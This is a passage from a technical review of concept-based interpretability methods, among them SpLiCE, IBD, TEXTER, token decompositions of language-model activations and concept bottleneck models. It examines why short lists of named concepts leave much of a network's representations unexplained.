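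The reconstruction does much worse when compared with the embedding itself. Bhalla and colleagues report that, even with a vocabulary drawn from CLIP's own training captions, its cosine similarity to the original was often no better than that of a reconstruction from 15,000 random directions. Random directions are a stronger baseline than one might expect, since the best 20 of 15,000 can cover around 30 percent of a vector's squared length.

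The cosine may also overstate how much the words contribute. If pairs of photographs have an average similarity of 0.3, the average image alone has a cosine of about √0.3, or 0.55, with a typical photograph. A cosine measured after SpLiCE adds the average image back would therefore be about 0.55 even with no words in the list.

As in the ResNet-50 test by Kůr and colleagues, the reconstruction error can lie in directions that hardly affect the prediction. Suppose z = (0.3, 0.1, 0.95), the text vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0) and the one for "cat" is (0, 1, 0). A reconstruction that keeps only the first two numbers has a cosine of 0.32 with z, but its score for "dog" is still three times its score for "cat". In CIFAR-100, the differences between the 100 text vectors span at most 99 of the 512 dimensions, so an error confined to the remaining 413 or more can't change a prediction.

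The zero-shot test also favours a vocabulary made of text. The same encoder produces the class vectors and the word vectors, so the vector for "dog" lies close to the one for "A photo of a dog", and preserving an image's coefficient for "dog" does much to preserve its score for that class. Random directions lack this advantage. SpLiCE's higher zero-shot accuracy therefore shows that the words retain much of the information needed to match images to CLIP's text prompts, but it doesn't show what other information the image embeddings contain.

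Accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when the researchers added the class names to the vocabulary. Many of the classes are animals such as the red-breasted merganser, a duck whose name takes more than two words. With the name added, the decomposition can use "red-breasted merganser" as a concept, which helps classification but, like ELUDE's unnamed feature for roadrunners, doesn't explain how CLIP recognises the bird.

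### Which design choices matter

Bhalla and colleagues varied one part of SpLiCE at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy, cosine similarity and agreement with human captions. They scored agreement by the distance in CLIP's text space between the words SpLiCE chose and the words in the caption.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| No centring | Worse on all three measures |
| Vocabulary written by a language model | Much lower accuracy and cosine |
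| Negative coefficients allowed | Slightly higher cosine, less agreement with captions |
| 5,000 concepts instead of 10,000 | Lower accuracy, same cosine |
| 10,000 words from MSCOCO captions instead of LAION | Almost no change in accuracy or cosine |

Requiring positive coefficients is evidently not the main reason for the poor reconstruction, because allowing negative ones helped only marginally. Doubling the vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 common words improved accuracy but not cosine similarity.

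The choice of vocabulary can affect how closely a reconstruction matches the original. *From Weights to Concepts* reconstructed the main directions of CLIP's weight matrices (their singular vectors) using several word lists. Concepts from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of everyday knowledge, gave a closer match than SpLiCE's list with every method and at every list length tested. If the ConceptNet list is longer, part of the gain would come from having more candidates.

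In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), which compares another decomposition method with SpLiCE, the cosine also rose with the number of concepts in the explanation. For the same number of concepts, it was lower for ViT-L/14, which has 768 dimensions, than for ViT-B/32, which has 512, because a list of, say, 20 words has more to cover in a larger space.

### Removing "glasses"

SpLiCE reconstructs an embedding as a weighted sum of word embeddings, so a user can delete a word and see what changes. Bhalla and colleagues set the coefficients of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero for photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They then used CLIP text prompts to classify whether the person wore glasses and whether the person was a man or a woman.

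| Image representation | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's own embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| SpLiCE reconstruction | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Reconstruction without the glasses concepts | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The deletion was fairly specific, lowering accuracy by 19 points on glasses and 1 point on gender. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the concept coefficients also fell more on glasses (from 0.88 to 0.59) than on gender (from 0.89 to 0.85). In the zero-shot case, the deletion didn't remove all the information about glasses. The paper doesn't give the share of faces with glasses, but if it was half, guessing would score 0.50, and the remaining words preserved half of the reconstruction's advantage over guessing.

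The same technique can correct a classifier. In Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with deliberately misleading backgrounds, most landbirds appear on land. A linear classifier on SpLiCE coefficients correctly classified 48 percent of waterbirds shown on land. After the researchers deleted "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all phrases containing "forest", that figure rose to 60 percent, while accuracy for landbirds on land fell by one percentage point.

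These experiments edit the reconstruction, which leaves out the residual. They show that someone who uses the reconstruction in place of CLIP's embedding can control much of the information a classifier receives. The residual could contain further evidence of glasses, so the experiments don't show how CLIP's own embedding represents them.

### Is the lost part noise?

The decomposition gives good predictions but reconstructs the embedding poorly. Bhalla and colleagues explain this by saying that the words capture what the image means, while the residual is noise: non-semantic detail that CLIP would not encode if it satisfied their second condition.

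Linear classifiers trained on full CLIP embeddings and tested on the reconstructions provide some support that doesn't depend on text prompts. On CIFAR-100, the score was 0.97 for the full embedding, 0.96 with three words and 0.97 with 23. On MIT States, a set of objects in various states, it stayed at about 0.883 throughout. These numbers are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't define the score, and 0.96 with three words is surprisingly high for 100 classes when full CLIP reaches 0.75 with text prompts. Since the score hardly changes with the number of words, it may also be insensitive to what the residual contains.

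Bhalla and colleagues' own examples count against a strict division between semantic and non-semantic information. Their second condition classes camera orientation and lighting as non-semantic, yet SpLiCE labels one photograph "macro shot" and another "blackandwhite bw", and they present both as interesting facts about what CLIP encodes. If these details can be useful, others in the residual may be useful too, whether or not they have names. The position or number of objects, for example, is hard to express in a list of one- and two-word phrases.

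Results on finding captions for images, and images for captions, support the same conclusion. SpLiCE's vocabulary did better than the alternatives when each image was described with few concepts. With more than 30 concepts per image, unnamed directions learned from images were slightly better at finding the right image for a caption. These directions evidently captured information useful for this task that the words did not capture.

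Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, attribute the poor reconstruction to the modality gap. They argue that image and text embeddings have different averages and are also arranged differently relative to one another. If so, some of the residual could be meaningful content that the image encoder represents in a way that no sum of text vectors can reproduce. Their method, GRACE, therefore does not try to match each embedding exactly. It learns a rotation of the word vectors and trains the reconstructions to roughly preserve the similarities between images. A second objective requires each reconstruction to be closer to its own original embedding than to those of other images.

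GRACE's requirements are easier to meet, but they tie the result to the names less directly. Rotating all the word vectors together before the reconstruction step could leave the reconstruction unchanged, because the learned rotation could undo the change. The link to the names comes from an earlier step, which measures how similar each image is to each word in CLIP's original space.

The evidence therefore suggests that SpLiCE loses little of the information used to match images to text prompts for common classes, but not that the residual is merely noise. One could test the residual directly by training classifiers on it alone to predict properties such as position, number, viewpoint and fine differences between species. If they did no better than guessing, the case that the residual is noise would be much stronger.

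Other researchers have applied the method to more than photographs. *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026) uses it on models that embed geographic locations in a space shared with text. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) decomposes text embeddings before and after a procedure that replaces hand-written prompts with learned ones. This avoids the modality gap because the embeddings and the concept words are both text, but the study does not test the effect of removing a concept.

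### Phrases for classifiers that never saw text

An ordinary image classifier has no text encoder, so its activation vectors can't be compared with words directly. One solution is to learn a map from the classifier's activations into CLIP's space. If a is the classifier's activation vector for an image, the analyst fits a matrix W and an offset b so that Wa + b is as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. Fitting the map requires images but no labels.

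Translating the whole activation vector tends to describe the picture instead of the decision. In an example from Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, an earlier method called Text-To-Concept explains a "cat" prediction with "cushions", because the cat is sitting among them. Their own method, TEXTER, tries to isolate what the prediction depends on before translating it:

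- It rewrites the activation vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns its own set of unnamed features, only a few of which are active at a time.
- It selects the six features that contribute most to the class score.
- It generates an artificial image that activates these six features strongly.
- It passes this image through the classifier, translates the resulting activation vector into CLIP's space, and returns the three phrases with the highest cosine similarity.

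For the cat, this gives "whisker spots". The phrases come from a bank of 130 for each class. GPT-3.5 writes 100 of them from the name of the predicted class, and a model that also receives the image writes the other 30. Explanations of a "cat" prediction will therefore sound appropriate for cats even if the retrieval works poorly, so choosing phrases at random from the bank is an important control.

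Yamauchi and colleagues made that comparison with deletion and insertion tests like those used for heatmaps. A separate model located each phrase in the photograph. They erased those regions step by step, or inserted them into a blank image, and recorded the class score at each step. Across five classifiers, TEXTER's phrases did better than random ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on insertion and 0.02 to 0.05 on deletion. For ResNet-50, the insertion scores were 0.490 for TEXTER, 0.482 for random phrases and 0.481 for Text-To-Concept. The gains are consistent but small, and the test used 100 photographs.

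The other comparisons are less informative. TEXTER's phrases matched its artificial images better than rival phrases did, but they were selected for that similarity. Text-To-Concept's phrases matched the original photographs better than TEXTER's did. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that such scores do not directly measure whether a phrase describes what caused the decision. They also acknowledge that their method cannot return a phrase missing from its bank.

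TEXTER ranks phrases by their similarity and doesn't combine them into a sum. It doesn't measure how much of the activation vector or the class score the phrases account for, so it gives no figure to compare with the share that named concepts account for in IBD or SpLiCE.

### Language-model activations as sums of tokens

Language models already have a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) uses these tokens to decompose the activations of Anthropic's Claude models. At each layer, the model has an activation vector for every position in the text. The researchers measured how a small change in this vector alters the final layer at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 texts. They combined this average effect with the weights the model uses to score each possible next token. This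 gives one direction per token at each layer, similar to a class weight vector traced back to an earlier point in the network.

They then approximated activation vectors as sparse, non-negative sums of these directions. In the middle layers, about 25 tokens typically improved the fit by more than random directions did, and together these tokens explained at most 10 percent more of the variance than the same number of random directions. They also built vectors for many concepts by taking the model's activations when it was asked about the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. Sixteen tokens accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of the variance of these vectors.

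The named part is small but has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude to think of a member of some category, such as a sport, then swapped one concept for another in its activations before it answered. Swapping the named parts of the two concept vectors brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainders, rescaled to the same strength. Each direction is defined by its effect on the words the model produces, which favours this result, much as text prompts favour SpLiCE's vocabulary.

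The remainder still matters for other tasks. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" token direction for the "French" one while the model read a Spanish passage, it answered questions about the language as if the passage were French but continued the passage in Spanish. In another test, the model wrapped lines of text at the right length even though no number appeared among its active tokens. Removing the ten strongest token directions at each position, across a wide band of layers, barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification but reduced accuracy to near zero on questions that required several steps of unspoken reasoning.

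In these models, then, the network uses much of the information that the tokens leave out, including some about how the named concepts are related. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, found in three open models that a linear probe could recover who did what to whom almost perfectly from the full activation vector. The probe did worse on the part made of tokens than on a random subspace of the same size. From a list containing "doctor", "nurse" and "treat", a reader could not tell whether the doctor or the nurse was the patient.

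## Why a fixed vocabulary leaves so much unexplained

Interpretable Basis Decomposition (IBD) left a mean residual of 65.9 percent, and attribute labels reproduced only 46.2 percent of a network's predictions about 16 groups of scenes. Results like these suggest that a short sum of named concepts cannot be highly faithful to a network that nobody trained to use those concepts. Possible reasons are that the list contains too few directions or the wrong words, that the rules that keep an explanation readable prevent a good fit, and that the network uses features that no word describes. The share explained by named concepts can also look larger than it is, because a concept direction can pick up evidence that doesn't belong to its concept.

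### More dimensions than concepts

ResNet-50's activation vectors have 2,048 dimensions, as do the class weight vectors that IBD rebuilds from 660 concept directions. Weighted sums of 660 directions span at most 660 dimensions, so almost every vector has a part that no choice of coefficients can reproduce.

Random directions show how large the gap would be if the names carried no information. On average, a random vector's squared length is spread equally across 2,048 perpendicular axes, so a random subspace of 660 dimensions captures 660/2,048, or 32 percent, and misses 68 percent. The table gives the average share missed when the analyst may use all the random directions with any coefficients.

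| Random directions | Missed in 2,048 dimensions (ResNet-50) | Missed in 512 dimensions (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 80.5% |
| 365 | 82.2% | 28.7% |
| 660 | 67.8% | 0% |

The 68 percent is close to IBD's residual of 65.9 percent, but probably by coincidence. Zhou and colleagues do not define the ratio behind their figure, and their method selects a small number of concepts with positive coefficients instead of using all 660 with coefficients of either sign.

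The dimension count is also a weaker argument than it seems, because class weight vectors are not random. Places365 has 365 classes, so its class weights span at most 365 dimensions. A vocabulary of 365 well-placed directions could rebuild them all exactly, and IBD has almost twice as many. The residual therefore arises because the named directions don't span the space that the class weights occupy. Training should bring the named directions closer to that space than random directions would be, since a classifier for "bed" and the class weights for "bedroom" rely on overlapping evidence in the same activations, but nothing guarantees a close match.

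In ResNet-18, by contrast, activation vectors have only 512 numbers, so 660 concept directions can rebuild any class weight vector exactly if the analyst uses enough of them and allows both positive and negative weights. Random directions would do the same, so an exact fit would be no evidence for the named concepts.

Classifiers can also become accurate using meaningless concepts. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) tested concept bottleneck models with random concepts on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Ordinary bottleneck models became more accurate as the number of random concepts grew. The paper's own design arranges decisions in a hierarchy to limit how much each one can draw on unrelated concepts. It resisted this effect better but still reached 75 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Penalising the ordinary models for using many concepts generally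 lowered their accuracy. A short list of concepts therefore gives some protection against a meaningless fit, and is also easier to read.

### What readability costs

*Overlooked Factors*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues, includes a study of how many concepts people can use, with 125 online workers. Three of the four groups looked at a photograph and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts it contained. The interface turned their answers into scores for four classes, and the workers then guessed which class the network had predicted. The fourth group saw example images of each class instead of concepts.

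| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Predictions guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

With longer lists, workers took more time and missed more of the concepts in the picture, but they guessed the network's prediction correctly about as often. The advantage over example images could easily be chance, because most groups had 25 workers and the standard deviations ranged from 22 to 30 points. The researchers also used only photographs for which correct answers about the concepts would lead to the network's prediction. The study therefore measured whether people can apply an explanation that works, and the errors came from people misjudging the pictures.

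The workers then chose between explanations of different lengths, knowing what percentage of predictions each one got right. Of them, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32. But nothing in the data changes sharply at 32, and recognition already fell between 8 and 16, so the limit is based mainly on the workers' preferences. The researchers acknowledge that developers debugging a model might accept longer lists.

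Keeping the list short makes the residual much larger, and requiring positive coefficients increases it further. For 660 random directions in 2,048 dimensions, the analyst could cover approximately the following shares of squared length:

| Concepts used | Any coefficients | Positive coefficients only |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10 of 660 | 4% | 3% |
| All 660 | 32% | 16% |

About half of all random directions point away from any given vector, and these add little to an explanation that can't use negative coefficients. Ruling out negative coefficients therefore halves the coverage of the full list. It reduces the coverage of the best ten directions much less, because the remaining half of the directions still contains good candidates. This may also explain why SpLiCE's short explanations of CLIP embeddings improved only slightly when Bhalla and colleagues allowed negative coefficients. Named directions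 should cover more than random ones, but keeping the list short probably still reduces their coverage more than ruling out negative coefficients does.

The cost of positive coefficients also depends on the class. Take "sofa" with direction (1, 0, 0), "cushion" with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a class "bedroom" with weights (1, 2, 2). With any coefficients, the best fit is

(1, 2, 2) = −0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 2)

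so a sofa counts slightly against "bedroom", and the residual has length 2.00. Without negative coefficients, "sofa" drops out and the best coefficient for "cushion" is 2.2. The residual becomes (−0.32, 0.24, 2), which has length 2.04. The fit is almost as good as before, but the reader no longer learns that sofas count against the class.

Adding "sink", with direction (0, 0, −1), leaves the residual at 2.04, because "sink" could remove it only with a negative coefficient, which the rule forbids. The rule therefore leaves a larger residual when a class depends on the absence of something.

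Some of the residual comes from an arbitrary choice of zero point. A classifier's prediction depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class weight vector changes no prediction. If we add twice the "sink" direction, (0, 0, −2), to all of them, the weights for "bedroom" become (1, 2, 0). "Cushion" alone then leaves a residual of length 0.40 instead of 2.04, even though the network's predictions are the same. An analyst could avoid this ambiguity by decomposing the difference between two class weight vectors, such as "bedroom" minus "kitchen", because the added vector cancels out. But the decomposition would have to allow negative coefficients, since a sink counts for one class and against the other.

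### Adding the missing words

If the vocabulary lacks "carpet", someone can add it. Labelling carpets in thousands of photographs is slow, but several recent methods avoid this labelling. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025), the user writes any list of concepts, and a segmentation model that accepts free text marks where each one appears. The method then describes a neuron by the combination of up to three concepts, such as "(cat and white) or dog", whose locations best match the neuron's activations.

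They tested it on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, dividing each neuron's activations into five ranges from weak to strong. For the strongest range, the average intersection over union was 0.079, compared with 0.070 for the same kind of explanation based on human annotations. Only 21 percent of the strongly activated area lay within the regions marked for the chosen concepts. Both versions used the same words from ADE20k, so the comparison shows that a model can replace human annotators for this purpose, but it doesn't test whether a larger vocabulary would explain more.

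*CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) translates an image classifier's activations into CLIP's embedding space, as TEXTER does. To measure a concept's contribution to a prediction, it masks the channels most important to that concept one by one and records how far the class score falls. Unlike a decomposition, this method changes the network's activations and observes the effect.

The method can score any word, but it often fails to locate the concept in the image. Kuroki and Yamasaki rated each predicted region on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is ideal, and counted a score above 0.5 as a hit. With a ResNet-50 and Broden's concepts, the hit rate was 24.7 percent overall, 43.6 percent for objects and 11.4 percent for colours, even when taking the best of four candidate regions. Kuroki and Yamasaki report that CLIP tends to capture an image's most prominent features and miss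 finer ones. They also warn that a very large concept set adds noise from irrelevant words.

Concept bottleneck models also show signs of incomplete coverage. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out that models with automatically generated vocabularies still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and concludes that their concepts lack some of the information in the images. Inaccurate concept scores could also explain part of the gap.

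An analyst can remove the residual entirely by adding the predicted class to the vocabulary as a concept. In the worked example from IBD, "living room" has the weights (3, 2, 6), which have length 7. If the analyst adds a concept called "living room" with direction (3/7, 2/7, 6/7), a coefficient of 7 rebuilds the weights exactly. A classifier trained on labelled photographs of living rooms would find a direction close to this one. The named share would then be near 100 percent, but the explanation would be circular, because it would attribute the prediction "living room" to the presence of a living room. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by using only Broden's object and part labels, which leave out its 468 scenes.

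Other concepts nearly restate the class. In a comparison by Ramaswamy and colleagues, IBD explained "water park" with roller coaster, hot tub, playground, ride and swimming pool. Kuroki and Yamasaki explain a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, partly with "fish". That concept rules out cars and dogs, but it doesn't help explain why the network predicted "tench" instead of another fish.

Another of their examples is more informative. ResNet-50 had misclassified an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch, and "yellow" counted strongly against the correct class. When the researchers masked the yellow regions of the photograph, the network classified the bird correctly. "Yellow" is useful here because it distinguishes two similar classes and is not a synonym for either. A sensible test for any added word is whether it separates the class from the most similar ones without being another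 name for it.

### Features without names

If networks use visual features that correspond to no human concept, as Zhou and colleagues suggest they may, no list of words would be enough to explain the activations fully. But we can't conclude from an unexplained residual that such features exist.

In the worked example, "sofa" and "cushion" leave a residual of (0, 0, 6) for "living room". The residual alone is not enough to identify what the missing direction stands for. It could be carpets, or the absence of a bathtub, which the positivity rule would exclude. It could also be a concept already on the list whose direction the probe estimated badly, or something nobody has a word for.

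Better evidence would start with a particular direction in the residual. Changing the activations along it should change the network's predictions. A similar feature should reappear when the researcher retrains the network or uses different probe images. No combination of words from a large vocabulary, even a nonlinear one, should predict the feature's value on new images. Finally, people who study the images with the highest and lowest values should be unable to write a description that helps others sort new images. Even this would show only that these people found no description, since a radiologist or a botanist may have a word for something that online workers can't describe.

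The unnamed features in ELUDE do not meet this standard, since some showed castle-like buildings or golf courses, which were easy to name.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) describe a borderline case in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Directions they had trained to detect "building" often responded to the upper corners of the image. They suspect that the corners help indicate whether a photograph shows an outdoor scene, and that the blank padding around the image lets the network encode where a feature is. A vocabulary of objects would not include "sky in the upper corner", but the phrase is easy to understand. The same is true of the information about who did what to whom that Dawlah and colleagues found in language models. A list of single words can miss features that a short sentence would describe, so researchers should check whether a longer description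 fits before concluding that a feature has none.

### Directions that pick up other evidence

Named concepts can miss some of the evidence a network uses, and a concept direction can also pick up evidence of things its name doesn't refer to. Cars usually stand on roads, so a classifier trained to detect cars can improve its accuracy by detecting roads as well.

Suppose cars move the activations along (1, 0) and roads along (0, 1), but the trained "car" direction is (0.8, 0.6), contaminated by roads. A class with weights (0, 5) depends only on roads. The best coefficient for "car" is 5 × 0.6 = 3, so the explanation attributes 9/25, or 36 percent, of the squared length of the weights to cars, although the class doesn't use them. If the vocabulary also contained an accurate "road" direction, the fit would use that instead, so missing words and contaminated directions can make each other's effects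 worse.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how much probes rely on evidence other than the object itself, using 148 object concepts from Broden. For "horse", they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then trained a second probe, using as positive examples images without horses that the first probe had mistaken for horses. The second probe never saw a horse during training. On images with and without the concept, the ordinary probes were right 81 percent of the time on average and the second probes 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The two probes' directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

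The researchers conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because the researchers used the first probe to choose the training images for the second. A probe trained on images that score highly along one direction will tend to find a similar direction, even if the first one represents horses quite well. Some false positives may also show cows or other animals that share real features with horses. A control that selected similar images without using the first probe would give a clearer answer.

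Other results from the same study support a milder conclusion. Images generated to match the ordinary "boat", "car" and "horse" directions contained water, roads and grass. Less of this background appeared when the researchers trained probes to match the object's outline. IBD also learns from labels for each position in the image, so its directions may contain less background than those of ordinary probes. The directions also represent their concepts to some extent. A small step towards "dog" raised the network's probability for dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, and for most other classes roughly half the time.

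Switching the probe images from ADE20k to Pascal changes concept directions as well as attribute explanations. Bedroom photographs in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same scene classifier to train directions for 32 common concepts on each collection. Each direction detected its concept well in the collection it was trained on, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was −0.02. Random directions in the network's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around ±0.04, so the paired directions were almost unrelated.

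Many different directions can separate the same images in a space this large, so the low similarity doesn't prove that either direction is wrong. But a decomposition uses the direction itself, so an analyst who switched from ADE20k to Pascal would subtract an almost perpendicular vector for the same concept, "rock".

Labels for single neurons changed too. When the researchers ran Network Dissection on 123 neurons with each collection, about half received very different names (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). One neuron was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 neurons passed the usual threshold for both names, so neurons that detect two things account for few of these differences.

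The probe images limit the share of predictions an explanation can reproduce, and this limit also varies. For the 365-scene classifier, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured a limit of 75.7 percent with ADE20k and 63.7 percent with Pascal. For the bird bottleneck model, it was 89.3 percent with CUB's test photographs. Unsuitable probe images therefore probably explain little of ELUDE's much lower result on birds.

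Concepts that the network can hardly detect are especially poor candidates for explaining it. *Overlooked Factors* reports a median adjusted average precision of 7.6 percent for Broden concepts and 37.5 percent for Places365 scenes. For CUB, the median was 2.3 percent for attributes and about 66 percent for bird species. IBD's explanations of ten random scenes had five main concepts each, and 36 of those 50 concepts were harder to learn than the scene they explained.

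The concept classifiers used a network trained on ImageNet, but switching to one trained on Places365 made no significant difference. However, some concepts had little more than ten positive examples, so a low score may reflect a shortage of labels rather than what the network represents.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is reasonable, but it doesn't select for relevance. The class "art gallery" scored 27.4 percent for ease of learning, while among its IBD concepts, "binder" scored 42.6, "drawing" 10.8 and "painting" 10.5. The rule would therefore keep "binder" and remove the two concepts that make sense. It also wouldn't exclude circular explanations, because the name of a class is as easy to learn as the class.

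### Leakage

The concept scores in a concept bottleneck model are supposed to contain only the named concepts, but training can add other useful information. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes experiments by Raman and colleagues in which such models kept predicting a concept after the researchers masked the part of the image that showed it.

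Espinosa Zarlenga gives a formal definition of leakage in terms of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C_i be the true label of concept i, Ĉ_i the model's representation of that concept, and Y the class. The representation leaks information about the class if

I(Ĉ_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

and leaks information about another concept j if

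I(Ĉ_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

The model's score for "black wings" contains more information about the species, or about the shape of the bill, than the correct answer to "Does it have black wings?"

Leakage can occur even when concept predictions are accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The paper measures it by sorting the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, then checking whether learned concepts predict the class better than the true labels do. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage more simply, as the model's accuracy minus the best accuracy achievable from the true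 concepts, or zero if the difference is negative.

Leakage is easy to see in artificial data, because researchers can choose concepts that are useless for the task. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model with continuous concept scores classified such data accurately even though the concept labels contained no information about the class. Its accuracy must have come from leakage. Versions that reduced each score to yes or no before using it performed worse on these tasks, as expected with useless concepts.

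Leakage is tempting because most vocabularies are incomplete. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that the chosen concepts limit how accurate an interpretable model can be. A model that exceeds this limit must be using information beyond those concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but thinks researchers should often allow such leakage. If the vocabulary for classifying animals lacks "scales", a model restricted to the listed concepts will struggle with reptiles, and few people would choose it over a more accurate one.

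He supports this with a bird classifier that could use only 22 named attributes and classified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. A second model, which also had 500 unnamed activations, reached 73.3 percent and detected the attributes about equally well. He trained it with an extra penalty for errors it made when given the correct attributes, which encourages it to use them. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, about as many as for two copies of the restricted model trained from different random starts (4.5). Without the extra penalty, only 2.0 were the same.

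The comparison suggests that the second model uses the named attributes in much the same way as the restricted model, but it does not measure how much of each prediction those attributes account for. Hundreds of small weights on unnamed activations can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy gain of about 26 percentage points suggests that the unnamed activations matter a great deal.

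Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that an incomplete vocabulary can't fully explain a model's predictions, even if the model has no leakage. This is true if the aim is to explain why the bird belongs to a species. But the named scores and their weights fully explain what the restricted model computed in its final step, including its mistakes, whereas they explain only part of the other model's final step.

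The same difficulty arises when an analyst decomposes a trained network. In IBD, the score q_i · a is a continuous number computed from the full activation vector, so it can carry any information its direction picks up. ELUDE's yes/no labels can't carry such information, which may be one reason they leave so much unexplained.

### Where the claim holds

A short sum of named concepts can sometimes be highly faithful. Six attributes reproduced 95.7 percent of an indoor/outdoor classifier's predictions, and a vocabulary that contained every class name could remove the residual from any last layer.

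The claim that a fixed vocabulary leaves much unexplained is much more convincing for an ordinary network with many similar classes, if the explanation may use only a few dozen concepts that don't restate the class, and if faithfulness means accounting for most of the class weights or most of the predictions. Even then, the claim describes a pattern seen mainly in scene and bird classifiers, and no theorem rules out a better vocabulary. Requiring positive coefficients makes high faithfulness harder to reach, but how much harder varies greatly between classes. Some features may have no name, and this may be important in the long run, but the results so far can be explained without assuming it.

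No one has measured how much each cause contributes to IBD's residual. A researcher could estimate this by refitting the same ResNet-50 class weights with one restriction removed at a time, first allowing all 660 concepts and then negative coefficients, and comparing each fit with one that uses the same number of random directions. If the residual fell well below 68 percent of the squared length, the short list and the positivity rule would account for much of the original gap. If it stayed near 68 percent, the 660 named directions would fit the weights no better than random ones, and the analyst would need different concepts or better directions.

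## Keeping an unnamed part beside the named concepts

If no practical vocabulary covers everything a network uses, researchers can add an unnamed part and train it to supply what the named concepts miss. ELUDE does this with low-rank unnamed features to explain an existing network without changing it. Other researchers build the unnamed part into the model that makes the predictions. That model can be accurate even with an incomplete vocabulary, but anyone who corrects a named concept must also consider how the unnamed part responds.

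### A residual predictor beside the concept scores

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) replace the last layer of a trained network. They project the network's activation vector a onto each concept direction to get concept scores, then train a new linear classifier on these scores alone. If the vocabulary lacks something the task requires, the new classifier tends to be less accurate than the original network.

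Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the hybrid version of this method. It has a residual predictor that takes the original activations and adds its output to the prediction from the concepts. If the residual predictor is linear, the score of class k is

score_k = v_1 (q_1 · a) + … + v_n (q_n · a) + ρ_k · a + b_k

where v_1 to v_n are the weights of the concept scores for that class and ρ_k holds the weights of the residual predictor. Like ELUDE, the method fits the named part first and the unnamed part afterwards.

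This order doesn't prevent the two parts from overlapping. Take the "living room" weights (3, 2, 6) and an image with activations (2, 1, 1), which give a score of 14. Suppose the only concept is "sofa", with direction (1, 0, 0), and its fitted weight is 1.5. To recover the original score, the residual predictor needs the weights (1.5, 2, 6):

1.5 × 2 + (1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 6 × 1) = 3 + 11 = 14

A user who sees no sofa in the picture sets the sofa score to zero, and the total falls to 11. Removing the sofa direction from the activations would have lowered it to 8. The difference arises because the residual predictor depends on the same number as the sofa score, so it still adds three points for the sofa. The larger this overlap, the less correcting a concept score changes the prediction.

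Some researchers add unnamed channels to reduce leakage. Sinha and Zhang describe work by Sawada and Nakamura, who argued that named scores pick up extra information because the bottleneck is too small, and who added unlabelled concepts to hold this information. That may leave less extra information in the named scores, but it doesn't stop the unnamed channels from learning the named concepts as well.

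### Corrections that change the unnamed part

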